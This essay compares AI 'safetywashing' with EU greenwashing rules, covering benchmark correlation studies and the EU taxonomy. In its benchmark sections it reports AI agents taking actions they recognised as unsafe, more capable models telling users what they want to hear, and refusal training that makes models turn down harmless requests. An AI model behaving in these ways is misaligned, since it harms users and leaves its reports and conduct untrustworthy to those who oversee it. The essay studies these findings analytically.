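# What greenwashing regulation teaches about defining and policing AI safety claims

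## What safetywashing is, and why greenwashing is the usual comparison

Greenwashing is the practice of presenting a firm, a product or an investment fund as better for the environment than it is. Safetywashing, its counterpart in artificial intelligence, is the practice of presenting an AI company, product or piece of research as doing more for safety than it does. AI companies regularly make safety claims, telling the public that their products are safe, that their research is safety research and that they are keeping their safety promises. Outsiders can rarely check these claims. Environmental claims were hard to check for the same reason decades earlier, and governments responded with legal definitions, compulsory disclosure, outside checks and fines. People who worry about safetywashing often return to that record for some idea of which remedies work.

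The EU's three financial supervisors, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, agreed on a common description of greenwashing in June 2023. According to *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023), from the securities markets supervisor ESMA, greenwashing occurs where statements, actions or communications about sustainability "do not clearly and fairly reflect the underlying sustainability profile" of a company or financial product. This description does not depend on motive. ESMA's guidance in *Addressing greenwashing risks in support of sustainable investments* states that a firm can mislead investors whether or not it means to.

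People arguing online about safetywashing disagree over whether the term implies bad faith. Some take it as an accusation that particular researchers are being dishonest. Others reply that money and reputation usually distort people's judgement without anyone intending to deceive. The supervisors' approach is more practical for a regulator because it compares the statement with the facts and doesn't require proving what the speaker intended.

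Official reviews have found greenwashing to be common. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of software for spotting it, cites two official sweeps. Australia's competition authority found in October 2022 that 57% of 247 businesses made misleading environmental claims, and an international network of consumer agencies found such claims on 40% of around 500 websites in November 2020. EUbusiness reports that a 2020 European Commission study found 53.3% of environmental claims to be vague, misleading or unfounded and counted some 230 green labels. A sweep screens claims but does not rule on each one, and every authority used its own test, so these figures can't establish a trend.

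### Where the word came from

The term "safetywashing" reached its present audience through *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The post begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spent little on maintaining it and many millions on television advertisements that featured it. Scholl took this example from a book critical of corporations and warned that it might be misleading. In Scholl's account, greenwashing can still do some good. For example, hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save a little water, and some of the people who put them up surely care.

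Scholl predicted that as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to portray their projects as better for alignment than they were. Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's reasoning, the work would gather feedback about what people prefer, which would help with alignment. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted to having read only the company's website. The word "safetywashing" may be older than Scholl's post, since one commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

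Six months later, in *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) compared safetywashing to greenwashing on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company can choose a convenient idea of safety and work on that, pass off other attractive qualities of its product as safety, or mislead people about how serious the risks are. Vaintrob suggested clearer definitions, outside validation and open criticism as remedies. These make up much of the environmental regulator's toolkit.

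Safetywashing differs from "AI washing", a term Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, uses for firms that exaggerate how much AI they have, for instance by relabelling a rules-based workflow as AI-powered. The two overlap in one category of Elsayed's typology, "ethics/trustwashing", where a firm publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

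### Why the claims inflate

Elsayed attributes both AI washing and greenwashing to companies knowing things that their audiences can hardly verify. A buyer finds out that an umbrella is bad when it rains, but drinking "carbon neutral" milk never reveals whether the carbon claim is true. Economists call such products credence goods because buyers have to take the seller's word even after using them.

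Suppose a company gains *p* if people believe its safety claim. Doing the safety work costs *c*, and outsiders expose a false claim with probability *q*, which costs the company *F*. A company that does the work and says so nets *p* − *c*, while one that only says so nets *p* − *qF* on average. The false claim is more profitable whenever *qF* is smaller than *c*. If nobody can check, *q* is zero, and the false claim is more profitable however little the work costs.

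AI buyers, investors and voters are all in this position, and for the most serious risks, waiting does not help them much. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a model is safe. After *n* independent uses with no failure, an observer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore requires about three million uses without a failure, and the inference holds only if future uses resemble past ones.

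Inflated claims may also drive out honest work. *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (2026) simulates a market in which firms can exaggerate their use of AI. Without regulation, exaggeration spreads quickly and genuine green innovation declines, because firms that exaggerate take market share and financing from those that do the work. In the model, stricter oversight of disclosure curbs the spread, but any single measure has a limited effect and a combination works better. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they show how the mechanism could work but don't estimate its size in real markets.

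### Four kinds of safety claim

The statements people call "safetywashing" differ a good deal in what would make them false. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes two examples from company documents.

- The product is safe: OpenAI tells users that it works "to ensure safety is built into our system".
- This work is safety work: Scholl's start-up describes its research as the safest path to general intelligence.
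- This share of our resources goes to safety: OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling AI systems smarter than people.
- We will do X before we release: OpenAI commits to testing its models, and having people attack them to find faults, before release.

The product claim is the hardest to settle, for the statistical reason just given. Whether a piece of work is safety work depends on what one thinks makes AI safe and on whether the same work makes models more powerful, a question that benchmark studies of safetywashing address. An auditor could check the resource claim by counting computer hours, but would first need to know which hours count as safety work, and that is disputed. A company can also set up a safety team, feature it in its publicity and give it little power, and an accurate figure for the team's budget would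 not reveal that.

By contrast, if a company promises to run a named test before a release, an inspector can check whether it did so without holding any theory of AI safety. The weakness is that the company can rewrite its own promise. In July 2026, a report from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company safety policies, saw a similar pattern. According to its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model, and the companies write the standards they are graded against.

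### Four remedies, and the argument for copying them

Environmental regulators have used four tools. A definition sets what a word such as "sustainable" may cover. Disclosure rules require a company to publish the facts relevant to that definition. Under verification, a third party checks those facts. Penalties punish false statements. In the arithmetic above, a definition gives outsiders a standard for showing that a claim is false, disclosure and verification raise *q*, and penalties raise *F*.

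AI researchers have already tried a small version of disclosure. In the comments under Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks pointed to X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire for authors who say their paper reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Authors must explain how the paper helps and give evidence that they are not just making AI more capable. Another commenter compared the sheets to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in, where everyone did what they had planned and then bent the answers to fit just before the deadline. That commenter feared the sheets would increase safetywashing, since almost any paper helps with safety if described abstractly enough. A colleague of Hendrycks conceded that people would exploit the form, but thought they would exploit conversation and blog posts more. A written answer at least gives critics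 something definite to challenge. The colleague also wanted to limit the form to papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, so that other researchers wouldn't feel pressure to invent a safety benefit.

The EU adopted one law against greenwashing and dropped another. The first, a 2024 directive, amended two older consumer laws to regulate vague and misleading environmental claims, as the European Commission explains in its guidance. Since 27 September 2026, it has barred companies from selling products with generic claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly". The dropped law would have set out how companies could prove their claims. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, concludes that companies may not make unfounded claims but have no clear way to show that theirs are founded.

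Spelled out, the argument for bringing the whole set over to AI has six premises:

1. Safety claims inflate because the words in them have no fixed meaning.
2. Somebody can draw a definition that separates safety work from other work.
3. When companies must disclose their activities against that definition, buyers, investors and voters learn something true that they can use.
4. Verifiers report truthfully what they find.
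5. Penalties deter companies from making false claims.
6. AI safety is enough like environmental performance for all of this to carry over.

If all six premises hold, the four remedies together should reduce safetywashing. A remedy can still do some good if its premise is only partly true.

Premise 1 is a little too strong. Vague vocabulary is a large part of the problem, but some companies make specific false claims, and defining terms does not prevent those. The Brussels Times reports that in an EU sweep of online green claims, traders relied on vague terms such as "conscious" or "eco-friendly" in 37% of cases, while authorities had reason to suspect that 42% of claims were false or deceptive. On those figures, at least a tenth of the suspect claims contained no such vague term.

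### The measurability objection

The main objection, raised early in the forum debate, is to premises 2 and 6. An inspector can check a company's carbon emissions or how a farm treats its animals, but nobody can inspect an AI company in the same way and say that it is doing safety wrong, because nobody knows the correct approach to safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by AI safety researchers Ren, Basart and colleagues, likewise calls AI safety "poorly defined and inconsistently measured".

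In one hypothetical case from the debate, a researcher thinks the arguments that AI could cause human extinction are flimsy, and so works on biased outputs and faulty medical diagnoses. The researcher believes this work makes AI safer. Someone who thinks AI safety is only about preventing extinction could accuse them of safetywashing, and the term would then be a way to attack people who disagree about priorities.

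Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, criticizes Anthropic from the opposite direction. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm that present chatbots do. She calls this a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself. Two critics could therefore both accuse a company of safetywashing and want opposite changes.

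Some commenters proposed narrower terms, such as "existential safety" for preventing extinction. A researcher who works on medical diagnosis could then no longer be mistaken for someone claiming to prevent extinction. This would clear up a good deal of confusion about labels, but there would still be no way to measure how much a paper has lowered the chance of catastrophe.

The objection also overstates how measurable environmental claims are. Carbon dioxide is measured in tonnes, but "sustainable" also covers water, wildlife and waste, and no natural unit adds these together. The EU's taxonomy, its official list of sustainable activities with the tests that each must pass, rests on decisions about what to count. Perhaps a public body could make similar decisions for AI safety. But a regulator who sets an emissions threshold can rely on a settled physical account of why emissions do harm,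 and AI safety has no equally settled account for its worst risks.

This severely damages the claims "the product is safe" and "this work is safety work", and partly damages claims about shares of resources. It barely affects a promise to run a named test by a given date, although it leaves open whether the test was worth running.

### Safety language as a shield against regulation

Other critics accept that companies do real safety work and ask what else the companies gain by talking about it. De and colleagues analysed how 75 public documents, 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, assign duties and claim authority. They finished collecting the documents in July 2025. The texts spread responsibility across companies, users, governments and civil society, but were vague about accountability, in the sense of who must answer when a system has actually hurt someone. On regulation, Anthropic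 wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about liability, in part because the wrong framework might place unfair blame.

The companies also described safety as a process that never finishes. OpenAI wrote that no amount of laboratory testing could reveal every way people would abuse its technology. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for the company, because it means a later failure does not show that the earlier assurance was false. This interpretive study compared the documents with one another, not with what the companies did, so it cannot establish that anyone's conduct fell short of their words.

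Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the discussion from language to law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that a firm can reduce the burden of law by designing around existing rules or by influencing future ones, and they count AI safety techniques as a means of influence. Their best example is evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments such as "if the model can do this, we will add that safeguard". They also call the science of evaluation "nascent", and Anthropic gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in its 2024 response to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The companies thus treat the science as mature enough for self-regulation but not for legislation, and more research funding, some of it from the companies, helps them maintain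 both positions.

Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and they cannot show how much the companies' arguments changed the law. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, and the final text does so, with exceptions for high-risk uses, but legislators may have had their own reasons. An immature science is also a reason to be slow about writing thresholds into law, even when the people saying so stand to gain.

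The companies also support some oversight. De and colleagues found that they favor enforceable rules that would require developers to publish their risk policies and test results. A company can easily accept such a rule if it still chooses the tests. But Premise 3 is about disclosure against a definition that someone other than the company has set.

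## Telling safety research apart from capability research

In 2024, Ren and colleagues followed their complaint about undefined safety research with a test that an outsider could run. It remains the most developed attempt to meet premise 2. They worried that a company could train a larger model, see it score higher on a benchmark with "safety" in the description, and announce progress on safety. They wanted to reserve the word "safety" for work that makes models safer than capability growth alone would have made them. Researchers call this differential safety progress.

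People had mostly decided what counted as safety research by argument or by who wrote the paper. Ren and colleagues distrust both methods, so they decided to measure instead. Work from a well-known safety team often counts as safety research by default, and the arguments tend to be equally good on each side. For example, one can argue that a smarter model will be harder to fool, but one can also point out that optical illusions fool very intelligent people.

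### From test scores to a correlation

The method starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks with a score. Ren and colleagues chose 12 general benchmarks, covering such things as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are widely spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, the model's capability score is

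*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Strong models do well at nearly everything, so this single number accounted for most of the variation among models. The share was 78% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 71% for chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions.

The next step is to score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversed where necessary so that a higher score means safer, and compute Spearman's rank correlation with the capability score. This compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If there are no ties,

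ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on the safety benchmark. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models, two general benchmarks and two safety benchmarks. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

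| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.8 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.8 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 1.0 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.1 | 70 | 55 |

When there are only two general benchmarks and they rise together, each gets the same weight, about 0.71. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on knowledge and 1.15 below on maths, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 1.15), or −1.8.

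On truthfulness, only B and C are out of order. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreak resistance, they add up to 26, so ρ is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A company that moved from model A to model E would more than double its truthfulness score without doing any safety research, but the move would not improve its jailbreak resistance.

Ren and colleagues repeated the calculation, replacing the capability score with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. They had compute estimates for 21 of the chat models, and the results were similar.

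### Which benchmarks track capability

The study covered 26 chat models, 27 base models and around thirty safety benchmarks. As a yardstick, the general benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average among chat models, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. A safety benchmark in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. These are some of their figures for chat models:

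| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
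| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In all, scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

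Small differences in a benchmark's design had large effects on how closely its scores correlated with general capability. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, asks some questions that the accompanying text answers and others that it leaves open. The correlation was 0.77 for the answerable questions and −0.37 for the open ones. BBQ included the answerable questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

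Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, most clearly shows how such a mix-up happens. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts. For a model that is right a fraction *a* of the time when its confidence is *c*, the calibration error is (*a* − *c*)², and the other part is *a*(1 − *a*), which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident, and another is right 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.24, where lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

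Based on these results, Ren and colleagues define AI safety in machine learning research as "clearly delineated research goals that are empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They want developers of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and companies to claim better safety only when they have made differential progress.

The weapons benchmark fits this definition awkwardly, because a correlation of −0.88 means that capability largely determines the score, so weapons knowledge is hardly "separable" from capability. Ren and colleagues accept the benchmark because the correlation is negative. Larger models do worse on it, so a company can't use it to present a larger model as progress. A regulator mainly needs to know whether a benchmark's correlation with capability is high and positive, since that determines whether the benchmark helps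 a company to safetywash. The correlation's distance from zero shows whether the benchmark measures something distinct from capability.

### Human feedback and truthfulness as hard cases

Much of what companies call alignment is training on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly two benchmarks of how well models please people correlate with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which another language model marks answers to 80 conversational questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Some base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. People like competent answers, so a more capable model wins more votes. Under the proposed definition, work that only raises these scores is capability research.

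The same training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, improve its maths and make its confidence match its accuracy less well. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the shallow adjustments that alignment training makes from the deeper ones. In its tests, the shallow adjustments alone were enough to remove unsafe and toxic answers, and they also raised scores in mathematics and truthfulness. Ren and colleagues found that chat models had 11.5% more calibration error than base models on average. A company can honestly report the refusals as a safety result, but presenting its Chatbot Arena rank as one would be safetywashing.

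So the test cannot determine whether "training on human feedback" is a safety activity. It can only classify the results a company reports from that training, which is a problem for any taxonomy that lists activities.

A truthfulness benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on whether evasive answers earn credit. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and its multiple-choice version correlated with capability at 0.81 in chat models and 0.70 in base models. Ren and colleagues conclude that it mostly measures accuracy. But they also had chat models write their own answers. When the answers only had to be true, the correlation fell to 0.33, below the 0.4 threshold. When they also had to be informative, it rose to 0.73. A model that replies "I have no comment" does well on the first measure but badly on the second.

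I think the multiple-choice result is still the right one to act on, because a larger model most easily looks safer on that version.

A benchmark for honesty would have to test whether a model says what it "believes", rather than whether what it says is true, because a very knowledgeable model could still be dishonest. The sycophancy result suggests that such a benchmark is possible, since more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

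### How stable the correlations are

A correlation of this kind depends on which models are included. In the invented example, leaving out model E moves the jailbreak correlation from −0.3 to 0. The real sample is larger, at 26 models, but still small. Even if those models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7, which is too wide to reliably tell a "low" correlation from a "moderate" one. They weren't independent, because eight of them were different sizes of a single model, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5.

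Some results also changed sign between base and chat models. CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for stereotypes, went from −0.32 to 0.29, and BBQ's open questions went from 0.31 to −0.37. Results at the extremes changed much less. QuALITY went from 0.91 to 0.89, and the weapons benchmark as a whole went from −0.91 to −0.89. A regulator could rely on the top and bottom of the table, but not on the order of the benchmarks in the middle.

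In the closest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked models alike. Capability benchmarks largely agreed even across groups, while safety benchmarks often disagreed even within a group. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were tied more closely to capability than to other kinds of safety. This supports Ren and colleagues, but the average difference was only 0.04, and the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior.

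The follow-up offers some evidence that the results are stable over time. When Desai and colleagues split their models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth pointed the same way but was statistically uncertain in the smaller samples. But these results are averages over many benchmarks, and a single benchmark's correlation with capability can still change. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI, a set of language puzzles written to defeat the models of its day, once measured something distinct from capability. By 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82. They propose recalculating the correlations regularly as training methods change.

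Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks using a language model as the judge ranked models similarly, and that sharing this format predicted agreement better than sharing a concept did. Many of the safety benchmarks that correlated highly with capability in the 2024 study are multiple-choice, while the jailbreak benchmarks have a judge score free-form answers. Some of the apparent gap between "capability-like" and "distinct" benchmarks may therefore come from how the answers are scored. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also uses a judge and still tracks capability closely.

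### Passing the test is not proof of safety

A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero and would pass. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not guarantee quality. Refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for turning down harmful requests, are a realistic example. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (a correlation of −0.42). A company could therefore raise a "distinct" safety score by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

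Refusals can also distort capability scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of 1,000 weapons questions in the same study, which counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Its score is therefore a poor measure of the model's knowledge. The score may partly reflect what a user could get out of the model, which is a different safety property.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) takes up the 2024 finding and proposes measuring harm more directly, by testing which malicious tasks a person can accomplish with a model's help. This is closer to what the public worries about, but it is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark because it needs human participants.

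### When capability itself prevents harm

The definition excludes some work that plainly protects people. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer patients dangerous advice, and that is a real improvement even if it also raises a general knowledge score.

Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers have limited time and should spend it on problems that will persist as models grow. If a fault is likely to disappear in the next, larger model, they argue, commercial pressure will lead companies to fix it anyway. This is a good argument about where to direct research money, but it doesn't rule out counting the medical improvement as a safety improvement. It also depends on a forecast that companies will keep scaling models and that the fault will disappear. Even if the forecast is right, the fault can harm people in the meantime.

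The two positions are easier to reconcile when the aim is to regulate claims. A company that says "Our new model makes fewer dangerous medical errors" is describing its product, and the statement can be true whatever caused the improvement. If the company says "Our safety research reduced these errors", it is crediting its research, which is misleading if it simply trained a larger model. The separability test should apply only to the second claim.

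Capability can also make a model more dangerous overall while individual safety scores improve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. According to *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its best-aligned released model and said in the same document that its overall risk was very low but higher than that of earlier models. Both statements can be true because a better-behaved model can still do more damage when it misbehaves or someone misuses it.

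*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks, AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This fits the 2024 results, in which scores rose with capability on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, but not on MACHIAVELLI, which tests behavior. Several agent benchmarks also provide preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are more vulnerable to attack.

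A less drastic way to separate the two kinds of progress is to apply a safety technique to one model and compare the model's scores before and after. Even the Brier score works here, because the underlying model stays the same. Ren and colleagues think a custom of making such comparisons is too weak. In research on how image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures, early measures controlled for general ability, but later work drifted away from them. That custom was voluntary, whereas a regulator could require a before-and-after comparison from any company that credits its safety research with an improvement, and use a benchmark's correlation with general capability to decide whether it needs one.

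### A second meaning of "safety washing"

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, uses almost the same word for a different problem, the "systematic overestimation of LLM safety by current evaluation infrastructure". LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. This overestimation can happen even if nobody passes off capability as safety. A jailbreak benchmark could measure something entirely distinct from capability and still overstate how safely a model behaves in a hospital or a law firm.

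The paper distinguishes this gap from ordinary distribution shift, in which a model's inputs in use differ from those in the test. It sorts the causes into five mechanisms and cites published results as evidence for each. It then combines the mechanisms in a Safety Washing Index, a list of criteria for auditors with four formal design requirements. It also discusses how outside auditors and regulators might use the index.

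The paper's abstract mentions "concrete empirical instantiations" of the index but reports no score for any named model. Such an index would need to pass at least two tests before a regulator could rely on it. The first is whether separate auditors reach similar results when they score the same models, which raters of whole companies often fail to do. The second is whether models with worse scores cause more problems in use.

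## How the EU taxonomy defines a green activity, and what it changed

A correlation can show that a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, but it can't be used to decide which of a company's activities count as safety work. Environmental regulators had the same problem with the word "sustainable", and the EU responded with an official list. *Regulation (EU) 2020/852 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), known as the Taxonomy Regulation, sets out when an economic activity counts as "environmentally sustainable". It was the only compulsory scheme of its kind in the world at the time, according to *How to improve the European Union's sustainable finance framework* (2025), a paper from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel. The environmental group WWF said in a statement published by EUbusiness that the taxonomy had inspired more than 50 jurisdictions to develop similar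 schemes. Its history is a good test of premise 2, that somebody can write a definition that separates genuine cases from all others.

### Six objectives and four tests

The taxonomy classifies activities, such as generating electricity from geothermal heat or building aircraft. It doesn't classify companies, because most companies do several things and some of those are cleaner than others. The European Union recognises six objectives that an activity can serve:

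- limiting climate change
- adapting to climate change
- protecting water and marine resources
- moving to a circular economy, in which materials stay in use for longer
- preventing and controlling pollution
- protecting and restoring biodiversity and ecosystems

An activity counts as sustainable only if it passes four tests:

1. Substantial contribution: it contributes substantially to at least one objective.
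2. Do no significant harm: it does not seriously damage any of the others.
3. Minimum safeguards: the company follows international standards on human rights and responsible business conduct.
4. Technical screening criteria: it meets the detailed conditions that the European Commission has set for that activity.

Most of the taxonomy's substance is in its technical screening criteria. Under the regulation, an activity harms the climate if it "leads to significant greenhouse gas emissions", but the regulation doesn't specify how much is significant. The criteria define, for each activity, what counts as significant harm and what counts as a substantial contribution.

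The tests do not allow trade-offs. A hydropower dam that badly damages a river fails, however much carbon it avoids. A score that averaged the two effects would let the carbon savings make up for the damage to the river.

Unlike the other tests, the safeguards test concerns the company rather than the activity. According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2025), a company must have procedures for following two sets of standards, one from the United Nations and one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the OECD or the UN updates its standards, the test changes with them.

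An activity can also qualify without being clean itself. "Enabling" activities help others to make a substantial contribution, such as by supplying parts for wind turbines. "Transitional" activities have no feasible low-carbon alternative yet. They must match the best emissions performance in their sector, and must not hold back cleaner alternatives or lock in polluting equipment. Gas later qualified under this exception. Bruegel objects that the exceptions for enabling and transitional activities make it unclear what the taxonomy measures, since "aligned" then covers both activities that are sustainable and those that might become so.

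### From a threshold to a percentage

Geothermal power has one of the simplest criteria. Since January 2022, a geothermal power station has qualified only if its life-cycle emissions, including those from building the plant as well as running it, are below 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. This unit counts other greenhouse gases according to the warming they cause. Two engineers who assess the same plant should get roughly the same answer, without having to judge whether geothermal energy is a good idea. Many other criteria have no number and instead require a permit, a risk assessment or compliance with another EU law.

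An activity is eligible if it fits a description on the list, and aligned if it also passes all the tests. Suppose a company has a turnover of €200m, of which €120m comes from activities on the list. Plants that meet their thresholds earn €50m of the €120m, but €10m of that €50m comes from plants that fail the harm test because they pollute a river.

| Source of turnover | Amount | Share of total |
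|---|---|---|
| Activities not on the list | €80m | 40% |
| On the list, misses the threshold | €70m | 35% |
| Meets the threshold, fails the harm test | €10m | 5% |
| Passes every test | €40m | 20% |

The company is 60% eligible and 20% aligned, provided it has the minimum safeguards. Without them, the aligned share is zero. In general, if activity *k* brings in turnover *r*ₖ, and *a*ₖ is 1 when the activity passes every test and 0 when it does not,

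aligned share = (*r*₁*a*₁ + *r*₂*a*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*a*ₙ) / total turnover

Each *a* is either 0 or 1, so a company gets no credit in this figure for a plant that has halved its emissions but still misses the threshold. Bruegel suggests a traffic-light system instead, with amber for activities in transition and red for harmful ones.

Reporting two percentages also creates a new opportunity for greenwashing. The company above could truthfully advertise that 60% of its business is "taxonomy-eligible", and many readers would wrongly take that to mean green. Steelmaking is on the list, so even a very dirty steelworks is eligible. A bakery may do little harm and still have no eligible turnover, because baking is not on the list.

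Large companies must report how much of their turnover, capital spending and operating spending is aligned with the taxonomy. Turnover reflects what they sell now, capital spending covers what they are buying or building, and operating spending covers certain running costs, such as maintenance. Suppose a company with 20% of its turnover aligned invests €40m this year and spends €30m of it on bringing plants that exceed the taxonomy's thresholds below them. It could report that 75% of its capital spending is aligned.

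That 75% depends partly on a forecast, because a company can count money spent under a plan to make an activity aligned, normally within five years, before anyone knows whether the plan will succeed. The Platform on Sustainable Finance, the expert group that advises the Commission on the taxonomy, sees a similar weakness in how banks and investors assess unbuilt assets. Its *Platform Response to the European Commission Consultation* (2026) warns that design specifications may not reliably predict how an asset will perform, such as what energy a ship will use or what cargo it will carry. The Platform suggests judging banks and investors on the design and operators on the measured results.

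Investment funds that present themselves as sustainable must disclose their aligned share too. A fund that makes no such claim must state that its investments "do not take into account the EU criteria". But the regulation does not stop a company with an aligned share of zero from calling itself green. The Commission's notice describes the taxonomy as a "transparency tool", and the company's advertising falls under consumer law.

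### Gas, nuclear power and control of the definition

Parliament and the member governments agreed on the four tests but left the criteria to the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission consults a group of experts from the member states, as well as the Platform, whose members come from public bodies, industry, finance and civil society. Either Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, can reject the Commission's criteria, but neither can amend them. Rejection takes a majority of all members of Parliament, including absent members, or at least 20 of the 27 governments.

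Even so, the work was slow. The European Commission set up its first technical expert group in July 2018. The criteria for the two climate objectives took effect in January 2022, and those for the other four took effect in January 2024. AI companies replace their models several times in that much time.

The first climate criteria left out electricity from gas and nuclear power. In 2022 the Commission added both, subject to conditions, with effect from January 2023. It argued that gas and nuclear power would speed up the move from coal and other solid or liquid fossil fuels towards climate neutrality, and that the criteria fit the EU's environmental objectives.

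The gas criteria were generous. A new gas plant could qualify if its life-cycle emissions were below 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, a limit ordinary gas plants cannot meet. But a plant that received its construction permit by the end of 2030 and replaced a dirtier one could choose between two easier limits. It could emit less than 270 grams directly per kilowatt-hour, or keep its yearly emissions to an average of 550 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years. A plant using either limit also had to switch fully to renewable or low-carbon gases by the end of 2035.

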